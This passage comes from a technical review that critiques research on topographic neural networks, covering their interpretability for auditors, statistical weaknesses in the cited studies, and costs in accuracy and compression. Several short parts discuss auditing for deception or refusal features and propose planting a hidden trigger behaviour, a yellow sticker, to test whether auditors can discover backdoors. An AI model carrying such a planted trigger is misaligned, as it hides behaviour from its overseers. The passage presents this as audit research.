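All of these possible advantages could be measured in Topo-Omni and its control with AlKhamissi and colleagues' existing localizers. The experiment would set equal numbers of units to zero, rather than subtract a vector, with units chosen by list and by outline in Topo-Omni, and by list and by correlation in the control. The outline would be useful if silencing its units removed face processing with less damage to the processing of bodies, scenes and objects than silencing the units from either list or the correlated units.

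## Reading and auditing a network through its map

Localizers and ablations both start from an ability that somebody has already named, but an auditor often doesn't know which abilities to look for. An auditor working for a regulator or a customer may want to know whether the model contains anything its developers didn't mention, and must give an answer that other people can rely on.

### What an audit needs

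An auditor must be able to tell what a unit or group of units responds to and share that knowledge with others. Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) argue in *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* that selectivity tables, circuit diagrams and feature lists stay in the notebooks of individual studies, where they are hard to combine or act on. The same criticism applies to a coloured sheet, because it is a selectivity table laid out as a picture.

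An auditor also needs a way to come across features that nobody thought to test, which a localizer can't provide.

A feature's absence is the hardest thing to establish. If an auditor shows a network 5,000 random images and none activates a certain feature, the auditor can say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 0.06% of such images would activate it. In a model that receives a million inputs a day, the feature could still activate about 600 times a day.

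A feature can also be active without showing up on the map. Suppose two kinds of input differ by a d′ of 4 along one direction in a layer of 384 units, and every unit carries an equal share of the difference with independent noise. Each unit has a d′ of 0.2. With 50 inputs of each kind, a typical unit's t-value is about 1, and after correction for 384 tests about one unit would be significant. The map would be almost blank, although a classifier that used this direction would be right 98% of the time.

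Sparse autoencoders don't remove this problem. A researcher chooses the dictionary's size without knowing how many features the layer has, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out. The network may therefore contain features that are missing from the dictionary.

### Are the units easier to read?

A workshop paper by Ranka and colleagues is the most direct test of whether topographic training makes a network easier to read. They trained ViT-S/16, a small vision transformer, on ImageNet-100, which has about 127,000 training photographs in 100 categories. They trained three networks, each from a different random seed, at each of three strengths of the spatial loss. The loss acts on the last set of weights in each of the 12 attention layers, and each layer's 384 output units form a 16-by-24 sheet.

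| | Control | α = 0.1 | α = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 61.2% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Monosemanticity of units | 0.234 | 0.235 | 0.236 |
| Effect of a category's top 16 units, relative to 16 random units | 1.68 | 2.27 | 2.79 |
| Average distance between the top 16 units | 10.60 | 10.53 | 9.95 |
| Active SAE features per token | 1,274 | 1,306 | 1,134 |

*Monosemanticity* means that a unit responds to one thing only. Ranka and colleagues measure it by

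$$M_u=\frac{H_{\max}-H}{H_{\max}},$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the unit's activity over the 100 categories and $H_{\max}$ is the highest value it can take. A unit that is active for a single category scores 1, and a unit that is equally active for all of them scores 0. If a unit is equally active for $k$ categories and silent for the rest, the score is $1-\log k/\log 100$, so the average of about 0.235 corresponds to a unit that responds to 34 of the 100 categories. The spatial loss made no significant difference to this. The share of units above 0.5 rose from 0.26% to 0.78%, but on a sheet of 384 units that is a rise from one unit to three.

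Ranka and colleagues acknowledge that the categories may be too coarse for this measure. A unit that detects only fur would be easy to interpret, but it would score 0.235 if 34 of the categories were furry animals. The result shows that units did not become more specific to single categories, but they may have become more specific to textures or parts without changing the score.

### Patching the most active units

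For 20 randomly chosen categories, Ranka and colleagues found the 16 units that responded most strongly to each. They copied these units' activity from an image of that category into the network's run on an image of another category, and measured how much the output score changed. They did the same with 16 random units and divided the first change by the second. The ratio was 1.68 for the control and 2.79 at the strongest setting.

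The 16 units described as a "topographic cluster" are hardly clustered. The selection ignores position, and at $\alpha=1.0$ the chosen units were only 6.1% closer together than in the control. That is about 8% of the reduction needed to form a compact four-by-four square, where the average distance would be 2.14 steps. Eight pairs of adjacent units placed at random on the sheet would have an average distance of 9.98, almost the same as the 9.95 in the table. There may therefore be some clustering at the scale of pairs, but an engineer who outlined one part of the sheet would miss most of the units.

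The results at $\alpha=0.1$ are a bigger problem for the topographic explanation. More than half of the ratio's total increase had already occurred there, bringing it to 2.27, while the distance between the units had fallen by only 0.7% (p = 0.66). Something other than proximity must have raised the ratio.

The ratio may have risen because the *random* units came to matter less. The paper reports the two effects separately only for $\alpha=1.0$, where the top units moved the score by 0.89 to 1.28 and random units by 0.34 to 0.40. If the top units had an effect of 0.9 in both networks and the effect of random units fell from 0.54 to 0.32, the ratio would rise from 1.7 to 2.8. Any network would probably show a ratio above 1, because highly active units tend to change more than others when a researcher swaps one image's activity for another's. Fairer comparisons would use random units with equally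 strong activity or randomly placed four-by-four squares.

The measurement also doesn't fully support the claim that the units are "causally sufficient" for a category. Ranka and colleagues measured the absolute change in the category's score, so a patch that lowered the score would count as much as one that raised it. To show sufficiency, they would have to report how often the patched network gives the category as its answer.

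The result is less certain than the headline p-value of under 0.0001 suggests. That value comes from treating 20 categories in each of three networks as 60 independent observations, but the categories in one network share all its weights. A test on the averages of the three seeds gives p = 0.082. Ranka and colleagues reasonably call this test underpowered, since three pairs are too few for most effects to reach significance. The three seeds' ratios at $\alpha=1.0$ were 2.53, 2.89 and 2.97, all well above the control's average. But a second list in the appendix, apparently from a single category, gives 3.77, 2.36 and 2.22. If both lists have the seeds in the same order, the seed with the lowest ratio in the first has the highest in the second.

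Ranka and colleagues also tried TinyViT, a four-layer network, training it once at each strength. The ratio was 1.19 in the control, 1.42 at $\alpha=0.1$ and 1.12 at $\alpha=1.0$, so the strongest loss gave no improvement. They suggest that a network may need more layers for the effect to appear, but TinyViT is also narrower and less accurate, and they trained it for fewer epochs. There seems to be no published replication in a larger network.

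Even if the patching result holds up, it helps with only part of an audit. Ranka and colleagues chose the units using the 100 categories, which they knew in advance, so their experiment tests whether a known feature has more influence over the output when one patches its most active units. It doesn't test whether anyone could discover a feature from the sheet.

### The sparse autoencoder results

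To measure superposition, Ranka and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on layer 6 of each network and counted how many of its features were active for each token (here, a 16-by-16-pixel square of the image). At $\alpha=1.0$ the count fell by 11%, from 1,274 to 1,134. They interpret this drop as a sign of a sparser and less entangled representation.

The counts don't fit the method described in the paper's main text. That method is a *TopK* autoencoder with 2,048 features and $k=32$, which keeps the 32 strongest features for each token and sets the rest to zero, so no more than 32 can be active. It would also give about the same count for every network. The appendix describes another autoencoder, which has 1,536 features and discourages activity with a penalty instead of a fixed limit. Its counts are 1,304, 1,316 and 1,189, close to those in the main text, so the main results may come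 from an autoencoder of this kind.

If so, between 77% and 86% of the dictionary was active at once, which is too much to be usefully sparse. The autoencoder replaced the layer's 384 units with about three active features per unit, and these features were harder to read than the units. Their average monosemanticity was 0.021 to 0.026, about the score of a feature that responds equally to 90 of the 100 categories. An autoencoder is supposed to produce sparse features that are easier to read than the units, so an 11% drop in its active features provides very little evidence about superposition in the network.

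Ranka and colleagues also report that the share of dead features, which are almost never active, rose from 0.2% to 3.8%. They take this as a sign of specialisation. But the number of features in use measures only how much of its dictionary an autoencoder uses. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, further evaluation is needed to show that those features match the model's own.

The drop may also come from lower accuracy, as Ranka and colleagues acknowledge. Across their nine networks, accuracy explains 72% of the variance in the number of active features. They offer two reasons to think that it isn't the whole explanation:

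- At $\alpha=0.1$ the number of active features rose while the number of directions needed to cover 95% of the layer's variance fell. This suggests that the autoencoder measures something other than dimensionality, but it doesn't rule out accuracy, which was also slightly higher at $\alpha=0.1$.
- At $\alpha=1.0$ two of the three networks had fewer active features than their accuracy predicts, by 54 and 37. The third had 21 more than predicted, so on average the three were only 23 below the prediction, compared with a total drop of 140.

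One could settle this by training the control only until it reaches 59.6% accuracy and then comparing the counts. Ranka and colleagues leave an accuracy-matched comparison to future work.

Ranka and colleagues' results also don't automatically apply to TopoNets. They say they test the published TopoLoss, but they credit it to Khosla, Murty, Tuckute and Kanwisher instead of Deb, Deb and Murty. Their version uses squared differences that depend on the overall size of the weights, unlike the blurring loss that Deb and colleagues published. The two groups also apply the loss to different layers of the vision transformer.

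### Topo-Omni's search for unknown networks

AlKhamissi and colleagues tried to find selective regions that nobody had described before. They used Spacetop, a public collection of brain scans from people watching 49 short videos, and proceeded in five steps:

1. They cut the videos into two-second segments and represented each segment as a vector, using a separate model called Omni-Embed-Nemotron-3B.
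2. They grouped the segments into a tree. Starting from single segments, they repeatedly merged the two groups that were most alike.
3. They compared Topo-Omni's activity for each group with its activity for all the other segments, which gave a t-value for every unit on the sheet. The group's score was the *median* of these t-values.
4. They went down the tree from the top, splitting a group whenever this gave subgroups with higher scores. Groups with fewer than 10 or more than 500 segments could not be end points.
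5. They used the resulting groups as contrasts for the brain scans of 83 people, comparing the response to one group with the response to all the others.

AlKhamissi and colleagues report reliable results for three groups: faces, animals and natural landscapes. Faces served as a check because neuroscientists already know that they activate particular regions. The response to faces was in the temporal lobe, though not exactly in the usual face area. Animals and natural landscapes activated parts of the prefrontal cortex, mostly on the right. The researchers believe that neither of these prefrontal networks was known before.

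Unlike a localizer, this procedure doesn't require anyone to name a category in advance. Of the published experiments with topographic networks, it comes closest to what an auditor would need, but the map contributes nothing to it. A median doesn't depend on where the units are, so shuffling them on the sheet wouldn't change any score. That is why a non-topographic variant of Topo-Omni could supply the scores too.

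Scoring by the median also makes patches harder to find. Suppose a sheet has 1,000 units, and a group of videos gives 50 neighbouring units a t-value of 20 and all the others a t-value of 0. The group's score is 0. Another group that gives every unit a t-value of 1 scores 1, although no unit is selective for it. The median therefore gives higher scores to groups that slightly change the activity of most of the network. An auditor looking for a small specialised region would do better to score each group by its strongest patch, which, unlike the median, would depend on the map.

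The first step limits what the search can find, because it groups segments using a separate embedding model. Suppose someone had trained a network to behave differently whenever a small yellow sticker appears. The embedding model represents the general meaning of a scene, so it would probably group pictures with the sticker with similar pictures without it, and the procedure would never test the sticker as a category. Grouping the inputs by the audited network's own activity would at least make it possible to find the sticker's effect.

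It is also doubtful that the two new brain networks respond to animals and landscapes. All 135 animal segments came from one nature documentary, and all 105 landscape segments from one video about mountain biking. Anything else that sets those videos apart, such as the music, the pace or the lack of conversation, could explain the response. The two sets of segments activated similar parts of the prefrontal cortex, which would make sense if the brain was responding to something the videos had in common. Scanning 83 people makes it unlikely that the response was a fluke of a few viewers, but other videos of animals might not have the same effect. AlKhamissi and colleagues list the reliance on a single dataset as a limitation and call for tests with new stimuli and participants.

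Averaging may explain how a single video could dominate a group. AlKhamissi and colleagues write that they averaged the sheet's activity over each full video. If every segment received its video's average, segments from the same video would be identical on the sheet, and this lack of variance would raise the t-values of groups from one video.

### Too many relations for a flat sheet

A broader objection to auditing by map is that a flat sheet may not have room to put every feature next to all the features it is related to. A unit on a sheet touches at most eight others, but a feature can be related to far more, and in different ways. A feature for dogs might be related to features for wolves, leads, barking, fur and children's books, which have little to do with one another. *When Trees Are Not Enough* (2026) makes a similar point about the features of sparse autoencoders and connects them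 in a graph because a tree can't represent all their relations.

A flat map can be forced to separate some closely related features. Suppose a network has 1,024 features, one for every combination of ten yes-or-no properties, and two features are closely related if they differ in a single property. Each feature then has ten close relatives, which makes 5,120 related pairs. If each feature gets one unit on a 32-by-32 sheet, only 3,906 pairs of units touch at an edge or a corner. At least 1,214 related pairs, or 24%, must therefore be apart in any arrangement. The true number would be higher, because no arrangement would use every contact for a related pair.

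This example gives every feature its own unit. Under superposition, a feature is a direction across many units, so it has no single position. Two unrelated features can then share most of their units, and two related features can be far apart. An auditor who looks around a patch will therefore see some related features, but can't conclude that all of them are nearby.

No experiment seems to have measured how many relations a topographic network loses this way. The argument also has several possible replies.

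The brain has the same problem and still has useful maps. *A theory of cortical map formation in the visual brain* describes how the primary visual cortex of some mammals combines gradients for position, eye, orientation, spatial resolution and the difference between light and dark on one surface. *High-dimensional topographic organization of visual features in the primate temporal lobe* reports at least ten significant dimensions in the feature maps of three monkeys, and the same in people. A flat sheet can thus carry many dimensions, but the brain achieves this partly by repeating features across the sheet. For instance, zones that prefer the same edge angle recur across the visual cortex, so that every angle is covered in each part of the visual field. *Coverage, continuity, and visual cortical architecture* describes the hypothesis that such maps are a compromise between covering all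 combinations of features and keeping the map smooth. Because features can repeat, an auditor who finds one patch for a feature may still have others to find.

Another reply is to put dictionary features on the grid in place of units. *Learning Hierarchical and Topographic Dictionaries with Structured Sparsity* (2011) arranged a dictionary for small patches of photographs on a square grid. It used a penalty based on overlapping neighbourhoods of three by three or four by four elements to encourage nearby elements to be active together, and the elements formed a smooth map of edge detectors. The features of a sparse autoencoder could be arranged the same way, and a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 would have room for a million of them. This would solve the shortage of positions, but each feature would still have only eight neighbours.

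A designer could also give the map more than two dimensions. Deb and colleagues chose a flat sheet because neuroscientists describe the cortex as one, and because it allows comparisons with brain scans and earlier models. Adding dimensions gives each point more neighbours, from 26 in a three-dimensional grid to 59,048 in a ten-dimensional one. But nobody can look at a ten-dimensional map, and ease of viewing was the main reason for having a map. Neuroscientists have the same problem with activity patterns that vary in more than three dimensions. They often plot only the two or three that explain the most variation, according to *Representational maps in the brain*.

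Finally, a map can be useful without preserving every relation. An engineer can use it as a starting point and compute the rest, for example by listing the 50 units whose responses correlate most with a patch, wherever they are. This is probably the best way to use a topographic map, although neither that list nor a graph of the kind in *When Trees Are Not Enough* requires a map. The dimensional argument therefore shows only that an auditor who relied on the map alone would miss things.

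### Deception, refusal and other safety-relevant features

No published study appears to have tested whether a topographic network makes it easier to find features for deception, refusal of harmful requests, flattery or anything else a safety auditor would look for. Researchers have mapped features such as faces, edge angles, verbs and arithmetic. The closest to a safety feature is Topo-Omni's region for theory of mind, since deceiving someone involves keeping track of what they believe. That region is only weakly selective, and researchers have not yet ablated it.

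The existing models are poorly suited to such tests. TopoLM and the language TopoNets are small models trained only to predict text, so they have not learned to refuse requests. Topo-Omni comes from an assistant model that presumably does refuse some requests, but its sheet formed while the model was captioning ordinary videos, which probably did little to activate units involved in refusal.

AlKhamissi and colleagues have released Topo-Omni's code and weights, so as a first experiment, researchers could now compare its units' responses to harmful requests and to similarly worded harmless ones. They could then check on new requests whether the selective units lie together and whether silencing them stops the refusals. Running the same test on the control would show whether the map makes any difference.

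An audit may have to find behaviours that nobody has told the auditors to look for. To test this, researchers could plant a hidden behaviour, such as a particular response to a yellow sticker, in some topographic networks and some controls, and leave others clean. Auditors who didn't know what to look for would examine the networks within a fixed time, using a map for the topographic networks and units grouped by correlation for the controls. The share of planted behaviours they found would measure discovery. The share of networks declared clean that really were clean would show how far to trust such a declaration.

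## What task performance is lost, and what is gained

Most topographic networks do slightly worse at their tasks than the same network trained without the spatial constraint. The table compares each model with its own control. Higher numbers are better in every row except validation loss, which measures the error in predicting the next word of unfamiliar text.

| Model | Test | Topographic | Control |
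|---|---|---|---|
| TDANN | ImageNet accuracy | 43.9% | 48.5% |
| TopoLM | Validation loss | 3.075 | 2.966 |
| TopoLM | BLiMP | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| TopoLM | GLUE | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Topoformer-BERT | GLUE | 75.3 | 76.9 |
| Topo-Omni | OmniBench | 43.78% | 43.70% |

ImageNet has photographs in 1,000 categories. BLiMP consists of pairs of nearly identical sentences, and a language model scores a point whenever it gives the grammatical one a higher probability. GLUE is a set of language tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, and researchers fine-tune the model on each task before testing it. OmniBench has questions that require combining an image, a sound and a text.

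### Image networks

TDANN learned without labels, so Margalit and colleagues measured its accuracy by freezing the network and training a single linear layer on top to predict the categories. With the spatial loss, median accuracy over five training runs was 4.6 percentage points lower than the control's, a relative drop of 9.5%. Judging by the reported test statistic, every TDANN run scored below every control run, so the drop, though small, is unlikely to be due to chance.

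Deb and colleagues report that performance falls from baseline by 6% for TDANN (5% in their appendix) and by 3% for a TopoNet with the spatial loss applied in similar places. At their strongest setting, $\tau=50$, the drop is 25%, compared with 41% for LLCNN-G, a network by Qian and colleagues that has lateral connections between neighbouring units.

They don't state whether these figures are percentage points or relative changes, and they seem to have mixed the two. An ordinary ResNet-18 classifies about 70% of ImageNet photographs correctly. A drop of 41 points would leave LLCNN-G at about 29%, far below the range of 45% to 75% marked on their graph. A relative drop of 41% would leave it at about 41%, near the bottom of that range. The 41% and the 25% are therefore probably relative, which would mean the strongest setting loses about 17 or 18 points. The 5% for TDANN, however, matches the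 4.6-point difference, not the relative change of 9.5%.

The comparison also depends on how many layers have a map. TDANN has eight topographic layers, and a TopoNet normally has 19. With all 19, the TopoNet's accuracy dropped by 7%, slightly more than TDANN's. With eight, it dropped by 3%, but Deb and colleagues don't report how smooth that network's maps were. A network can keep more accuracy by forming less of a map, so a smaller drop is an advantage only if the maps are equally orderly.

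TopoNets are much more accurate than TDANN, but mostly because they were trained with labels, while TDANN was self-supervised. Even TDANN's control, which has no spatial loss, scores more than 20 points below an ordinary ResNet-18 trained with labels.

Measuring each network's drop in accuracy against its own control only partly makes TopoNets and TDANN comparable. A TopoNet's task loss trains it to classify, so it counteracts any harm the spatial loss does to classification. TDANN's task loss trains it to match altered copies of an image, so it does not protect classification accuracy in this way, and researchers measure that accuracy only after training. The same strength of spatial loss also affects supervised and self-supervised networks differently. In Margalit and colleagues' comparison, only the self-supervised network formed category patches. To find out which spatial loss reduces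 accuracy less, researchers would have to train both networks on the same task until their maps were equally smooth.

A larger network can make up for the lost accuracy, since a TopoNet based on ResNet-50 with $\tau=1$ did about as well as an ordinary ResNet-18. But ResNet-50 has more than twice as many parameters as ResNet-18 and usually scores at least 76% without a spatial loss, so adding the map here cancelled roughly all the accuracy gained from the larger network.

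Performance losses can be much smaller at weaker settings. Ranka and colleagues' vision transformer, for example, lost 1.6 points at their strongest setting and nothing at a weaker one.

### Language models

TopoLM's validation loss is 0.109 higher than its control's. Perplexity, the exponential of this loss, is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among. TopoLM's perplexity is 21.6, about 12% higher than the control's 19.4.

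Guessing scores 0.50 on BLiMP. TopoLM scores 0.71, or 0.21 above chance, and the control scores 0.76, or 0.26 above chance, so the spatial loss removed about a fifth of the control's above-chance accuracy. Rathi and colleagues write that the map causes virtually no drop in performance, which understates the drop on BLiMP.

TopoLM scored three points higher than its control on GLUE. Rathi and colleagues suggest that the spatial loss, which they left on during fine-tuning, acts as regularization. This is plausible, but they report one score per model and don't report how much scores vary between runs, and some GLUE tasks have only a few hundred test questions. If they are right, a control trained with more weight decay or another ordinary regularizer might improve by as much.

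How much performance Topoformer-BERT loses depends on which model it is compared with. It has one attention head per layer, whereas an ordinary transformer has several. *Topoformer* reports GLUE scores of 75.3 for the topographic model, 76.9 for an ordinary model with one head and 78.1 for one with several. The local wiring therefore lowers the score by 1.6 points, but someone choosing a Topoformer over a normal model with several heads would give up 2.8 points.

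Nearly half of the 1.6 points comes from one task, rating how similar two sentences are in meaning, where the score fell from 82.1 to 75.1. The topographic model did slightly better than its single-head control at judging the sentiment of film reviews. Performance dropped more in the one-layer Topoformer, trained only on film reviews. Its accuracy was 0.83 without topography, 0.81 with spatial querying, and 0.75 with both spatial querying and spatial reweighting.

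Deb and colleagues found that their GPT-Neo TopoNets performed comparably to the baseline on BLiMP and their NanoGPT TopoNets came close, with small drops as $\tau$ increased. They also tested NanoGPT after different amounts of training, from 1 billion to 10 billion tokens. The gap did not seem to grow, but it didn't disappear either, as it might have if topographic models only learned more slowly.

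BLiMP scores may not reflect all of the lost performance, since a model can get worse at predicting text without changing which of two sentences it prefers. Deb and colleagues also tested GPT-Neo on a collection of web pages and plotted values from 4.6 to 5.0. They label these values perplexity, but they are more likely to be losses, given the model's size and that it was trained only on Wikipedia. If so, perplexity rises by about 10% for each increase of 0.1 on the plot.

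### Why Topo-Omni kept its score

Topo-Omni scored 43.78% on OmniBench, one question better than its control. The percentages AlKhamissi and colleagues report correspond to 500 and 499 correct answers out of 1,142.

The original Qwen model, before any fine-tuning, answered 495 correctly, five fewer than Topo-Omni, and the significance test for this difference gives p = 0.405. For a test of this kind, that difference and p-value imply that only 23 questions changed between right and wrong. Topo-Omni got 14 of them right, and the original model got the other nine. With so few changes, Topo-Omni is unlikely to have lost more than about half a point on this benchmark.

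But the small number of changes also limits what we can conclude about topography. The fine-tuning was brief and rewarded Topo-Omni for reproducing the original model's captions, and the projections onto the sheet can absorb much of the spatial loss. The benchmark result shows that one can add a map to a trained model with little change to its behaviour. It gives little information about how much a spatial loss would reduce performance if applied during the original training of a model this size, while the model is still learning its features.

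### How similar neighbours reduce dimensionality

The usual explanation for the lost performance is that neighbouring units respond similarly, which leaves the layer with fewer independent directions. This lowers its effective dimensionality, $ED=(\sum_i\lambda_i)^2/\sum_i\lambda_i^2$, where each $\lambda_i$ is the variance along one principal component. For example, if four units each have variance 1 and are uncorrelated, every $\lambda_i$ is 1 and $ED$ is 4. If they instead form two pairs of neighbours, with a correlation of 0.8 within each pair and none between the pairs, the $\lambda_i$ become 1.8, 1.8, 0.2 and 0.2, and $ED$ falls to $16/6.56$, or about 2.44.

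Margalit and colleagues measured effective dimensionality in the late layer of their networks. At $\alpha=0.25$, it fell by about half in the self-supervised network and from 76.8 to 42.7 in the label-trained one, but the self-supervised network's accuracy fell by less than a tenth. Accuracy need not fall with dimensionality, since a later layer can still use directions with low variance.

Deb and colleagues asked whether the fall in effective dimensionality comes from topography or from poorer task performance. Across their models, effective dimensionality correlated with map smoothness at −0.85 in vision and −0.96 in language. Its correlations with task performance, 0.64 and 0.37, were not significant. They conclude that topography explains the fall, not task performance.

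The correlations with smoothness are less informative than they look. For $n$ units of equal variance, the formula above is the same as

$$ED=\frac{n^2}{\sum_{i,j}r_{ij}^2},$$

where $r_{ij}$ is the correlation between units $i$ and $j$. Effective dimensionality is therefore a summary of how strongly the units correlate. Deb and colleagues' smoothness score is the difference between the highest and lowest correlations on a curve that plots correlation against distance. Both numbers come from the correlations between units, so making neighbours more alike will tend to raise one and lower the other.

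It is also too early to rule out a link with task performance. Judging by the p-values, the correlations come from only about nine vision models and seven language models. With nine models, even a correlation of 0.64 isn't significant. Deb and colleagues report that the correlations with smoothness and with performance differ significantly. But in vision one is negative and the other positive, so they can differ significantly even if they are about equally strong. Comparing only their strengths, and treating the correlations as independent, gives a p-value of about 0.4 in vision and 0.03 in language.

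In GPT-Neo, the weakest topographic setting unexpectedly had a higher effective dimensionality than the baseline, and only stronger settings lowered it.

### Pruning

The main practical gain Deb and colleagues report is that TopoNets are easier to compress. In their first test, they set up to 80% of the weights to zero, starting with the smallest in magnitude, without retraining. Performance dropped less in the TopoNet versions of ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and GPT-Neo than in the baseline versions.

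For someone who wants a compressed model, accuracy after pruning matters more than the size of the drop. Suppose pruning lowers a baseline's accuracy from 70% to 30% and a TopoNet's from 55% to 30%. The TopoNet loses 25 points instead of 40, but the two pruned networks are equally accurate.

Deb and colleagues interpret the result as evidence that TopoNets have sparser weights, meaning that more weights are close to zero. Redundancy could produce the same result, since near-copies of a damaged unit can compensate for it. Comparing the weight distributions would help distinguish the two explanations.

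The savings from zeroing scattered weights are also smaller than the percentages, because ordinary hardware still stores and multiplies the zeros unless the software uses a special format for them.

### Shrinking the sheet

In the second test, Deb and colleagues removed parameters from GPT-Neo by treating each sheet of weights as a picture and reducing its resolution:

1. They arranged the layer's weights on the sheet and shrank it in both directions, so that one new unit replaced several neighbours.
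2. They multiplied the layer's input by this smaller set of weights.
3. They enlarged the result to the original size of the sheet and added the original biases, so that the next layer received the number of values it expected.

Shrinking the topographic layers by 80% cut the whole model by 19%, from 125.6 million to 102.3 million parameters. The reduction is limited because the topographic layers contain only about 28 million of the model's weights (12 blocks with 768 × 3,072 each). The models still performed well, especially those with the strongest topography. In a repeat of the test on NanoGPT, the model with $\tau=50$ did significantly better after shrinking than the baseline and the models with weaker topography.

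The baseline was bound to do badly in this comparison because its units are in no particular order, so shrinking its sheet merges unrelated units. An engineer compressing an ordinary model would first group units with similar weights, or use a standard method such as replacing a large matrix with the product of two smaller ones. The obvious alternative is to train an ordinary model with 102 million parameters. If it predicted text as well as the shrunken TopoNet, the parameters removed from the larger TopoNet would have served no purpose.

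The method reduces the image networks' accuracy to zero, so neighbouring filters in these networks cannot simply replace one another, even though the maps look smooth. Deb and colleagues attribute the failure to limitations of the architecture.

### Fine-tuning, brain data and wiring

Deb and colleagues also fine-tuned NanoGPT on Shakespeare and on Python code with LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. The topographic models improved more than the baseline. On Python, for example, the smallest version of LoRA reduced the loss by 0.61 in the baseline and by 0.64 and 0.72 in the two topographic models. As with pruning, these reductions don't show which model ended up better, because a model that starts with a higher loss has more room to improve and they don't list the final losses.

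Topography may make a network a better model of the brain, depending on the measure. The table gives Deb and colleagues' scores for how well ResNet-18 predicts recordings from four visual areas, ordered from earliest to latest. The more relevant comparison is with the same network trained without topography, although Deb and colleagues emphasise that their TopoNets do better than TDANN.

| | V1 | V2 | V4 | IT |
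|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.691 | 0.304 | 0.235 | 0.595 |
| TopoNet, τ = 10 | 0.712 | 0.304 | 0.292 | 0.572 |
| TopoNet, τ = 50 | 0.667 | 0.266 | 0.355 | 0.537 |

Topography clearly helps in V4 and seems to do some harm in IT, the area with the category patches. Margalit and colleagues found that TDANN predicted brain activity about as well as its control when they combined many units to predict each response. It did better than the control only when they matched single units to single points in the brain scan. TopoLM and Topo-Omni predict brain activity about as well as their controls.

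Margalit and colleagues also estimated how much wiring each network would need if it were a brain. They placed imaginary fibres between neighbouring layers until every active unit was close to a fibre, then added up the fibre lengths. Networks trained with a stronger spatial loss needed shorter fibres but were less accurate. The shorter wiring matters for theories of the cortex, but it doesn't make the networks more efficient to run in software.

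### Computing overhead

The simplest methods add little computation to training. In preliminary tests, Deb and colleagues measured an overhead of 1–2% for TopoLoss, which takes two or three additional lines of code. The loss depends only on the weights, so the computation it adds to each training step does not grow with batch size.

Losses that compare responses take more computation to scale up, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of units. TopoLM's sheets of 784 units have about 307,000 pairs each, while a sheet of 8,192 units would have 33.5 million. Sampling a fixed number of neighbourhoods limits the computation, but the loss then compares a smaller share of the pairs at each step as the sheet grows.

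Preparation can take more work than applying the spatial loss. TDANN's method requires a fully trained ordinary network before the main training begins, which nearly doubles the work for the first model. Searching for a good $\alpha$ for every new model, as Rathi and colleagues did for TopoLM, would add far more than 1–2% to the work.

After training, most topographic networks take no more compute to run than ordinary ones, because the computation doesn't use the units' positions. Topo-Omni is an exception because it passes its activity through the sheet. If the projections are invertible, an engineer could remove them after training without changing the outputs, but would lose direct access to the sheet.

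### Scale

The TopoLM and TopoNet language models were trained from scratch and have only about 125 million parameters, roughly a thousandth as many as the largest ordinary model in Han and colleagues' ablation experiments (123 billion). Topo-Omni started from a model with about 3 billion parameters and had very little additional training. None of these experiments measures how training with a spatial loss would affect a frontier model's task performance.

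Deb and colleagues don't expect difficulties in applying TopoLoss to larger architectures, but they leave this to future work and propose looking for "scaling laws" that relate the drop in performance to model size and data. The drop could shrink or grow with model size. A larger network may have more spare units, so it could lose less when some become near-copies of others. But if it has also learned many more features and stores several in each unit, a constraint that makes neighbours alike would interfere with more of them. The performance gap stayed flat from 1 billion to 10 billion tokens, but model size was fixed, so this result doesn't show how the gap changes with size.

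### What a fair test would hold fixed

A fair test would train the topographic network and its control with the same architecture, task loss, data and number of training steps, and put equal effort into tuning each one's settings. Apart from $\alpha$, Rathi and colleagues used the same settings for TopoLM and its control, but those settings may suit one model better than the other. Training each model several times would show whether a difference of a few points is larger than the variation between runs.

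Researchers comparing two spatial losses would also have to measure map smoothness in the same layers and with the same method, since $\alpha$ and $\tau$ are on different scales. A curve of task performance against smoothness would be more useful than a single pair of scores. Deb and colleagues plot such a curve for their own models, but the other networks on the plot differ in training method or in the number of topographic layers.

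Changes in accuracy, BLiMP score and validation loss are hard to compare with one another, so it would help to express each drop in performance as a number of parameters. Researchers could train ordinary networks of several sizes and find the smallest that does as well as the topographic one. If an ordinary model with 100 million parameters matched a topographic one with 125 million, the loss from adding the map would be equivalent to 25 million parameters. The same ordinary models would also provide the comparison that is missing for the shrunken TopoNets.

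An inspector can also fit a map to an ordinary network after training, without reducing its task performance. A topographic network would have to improve on such a map enough to justify whatever performance it loses.
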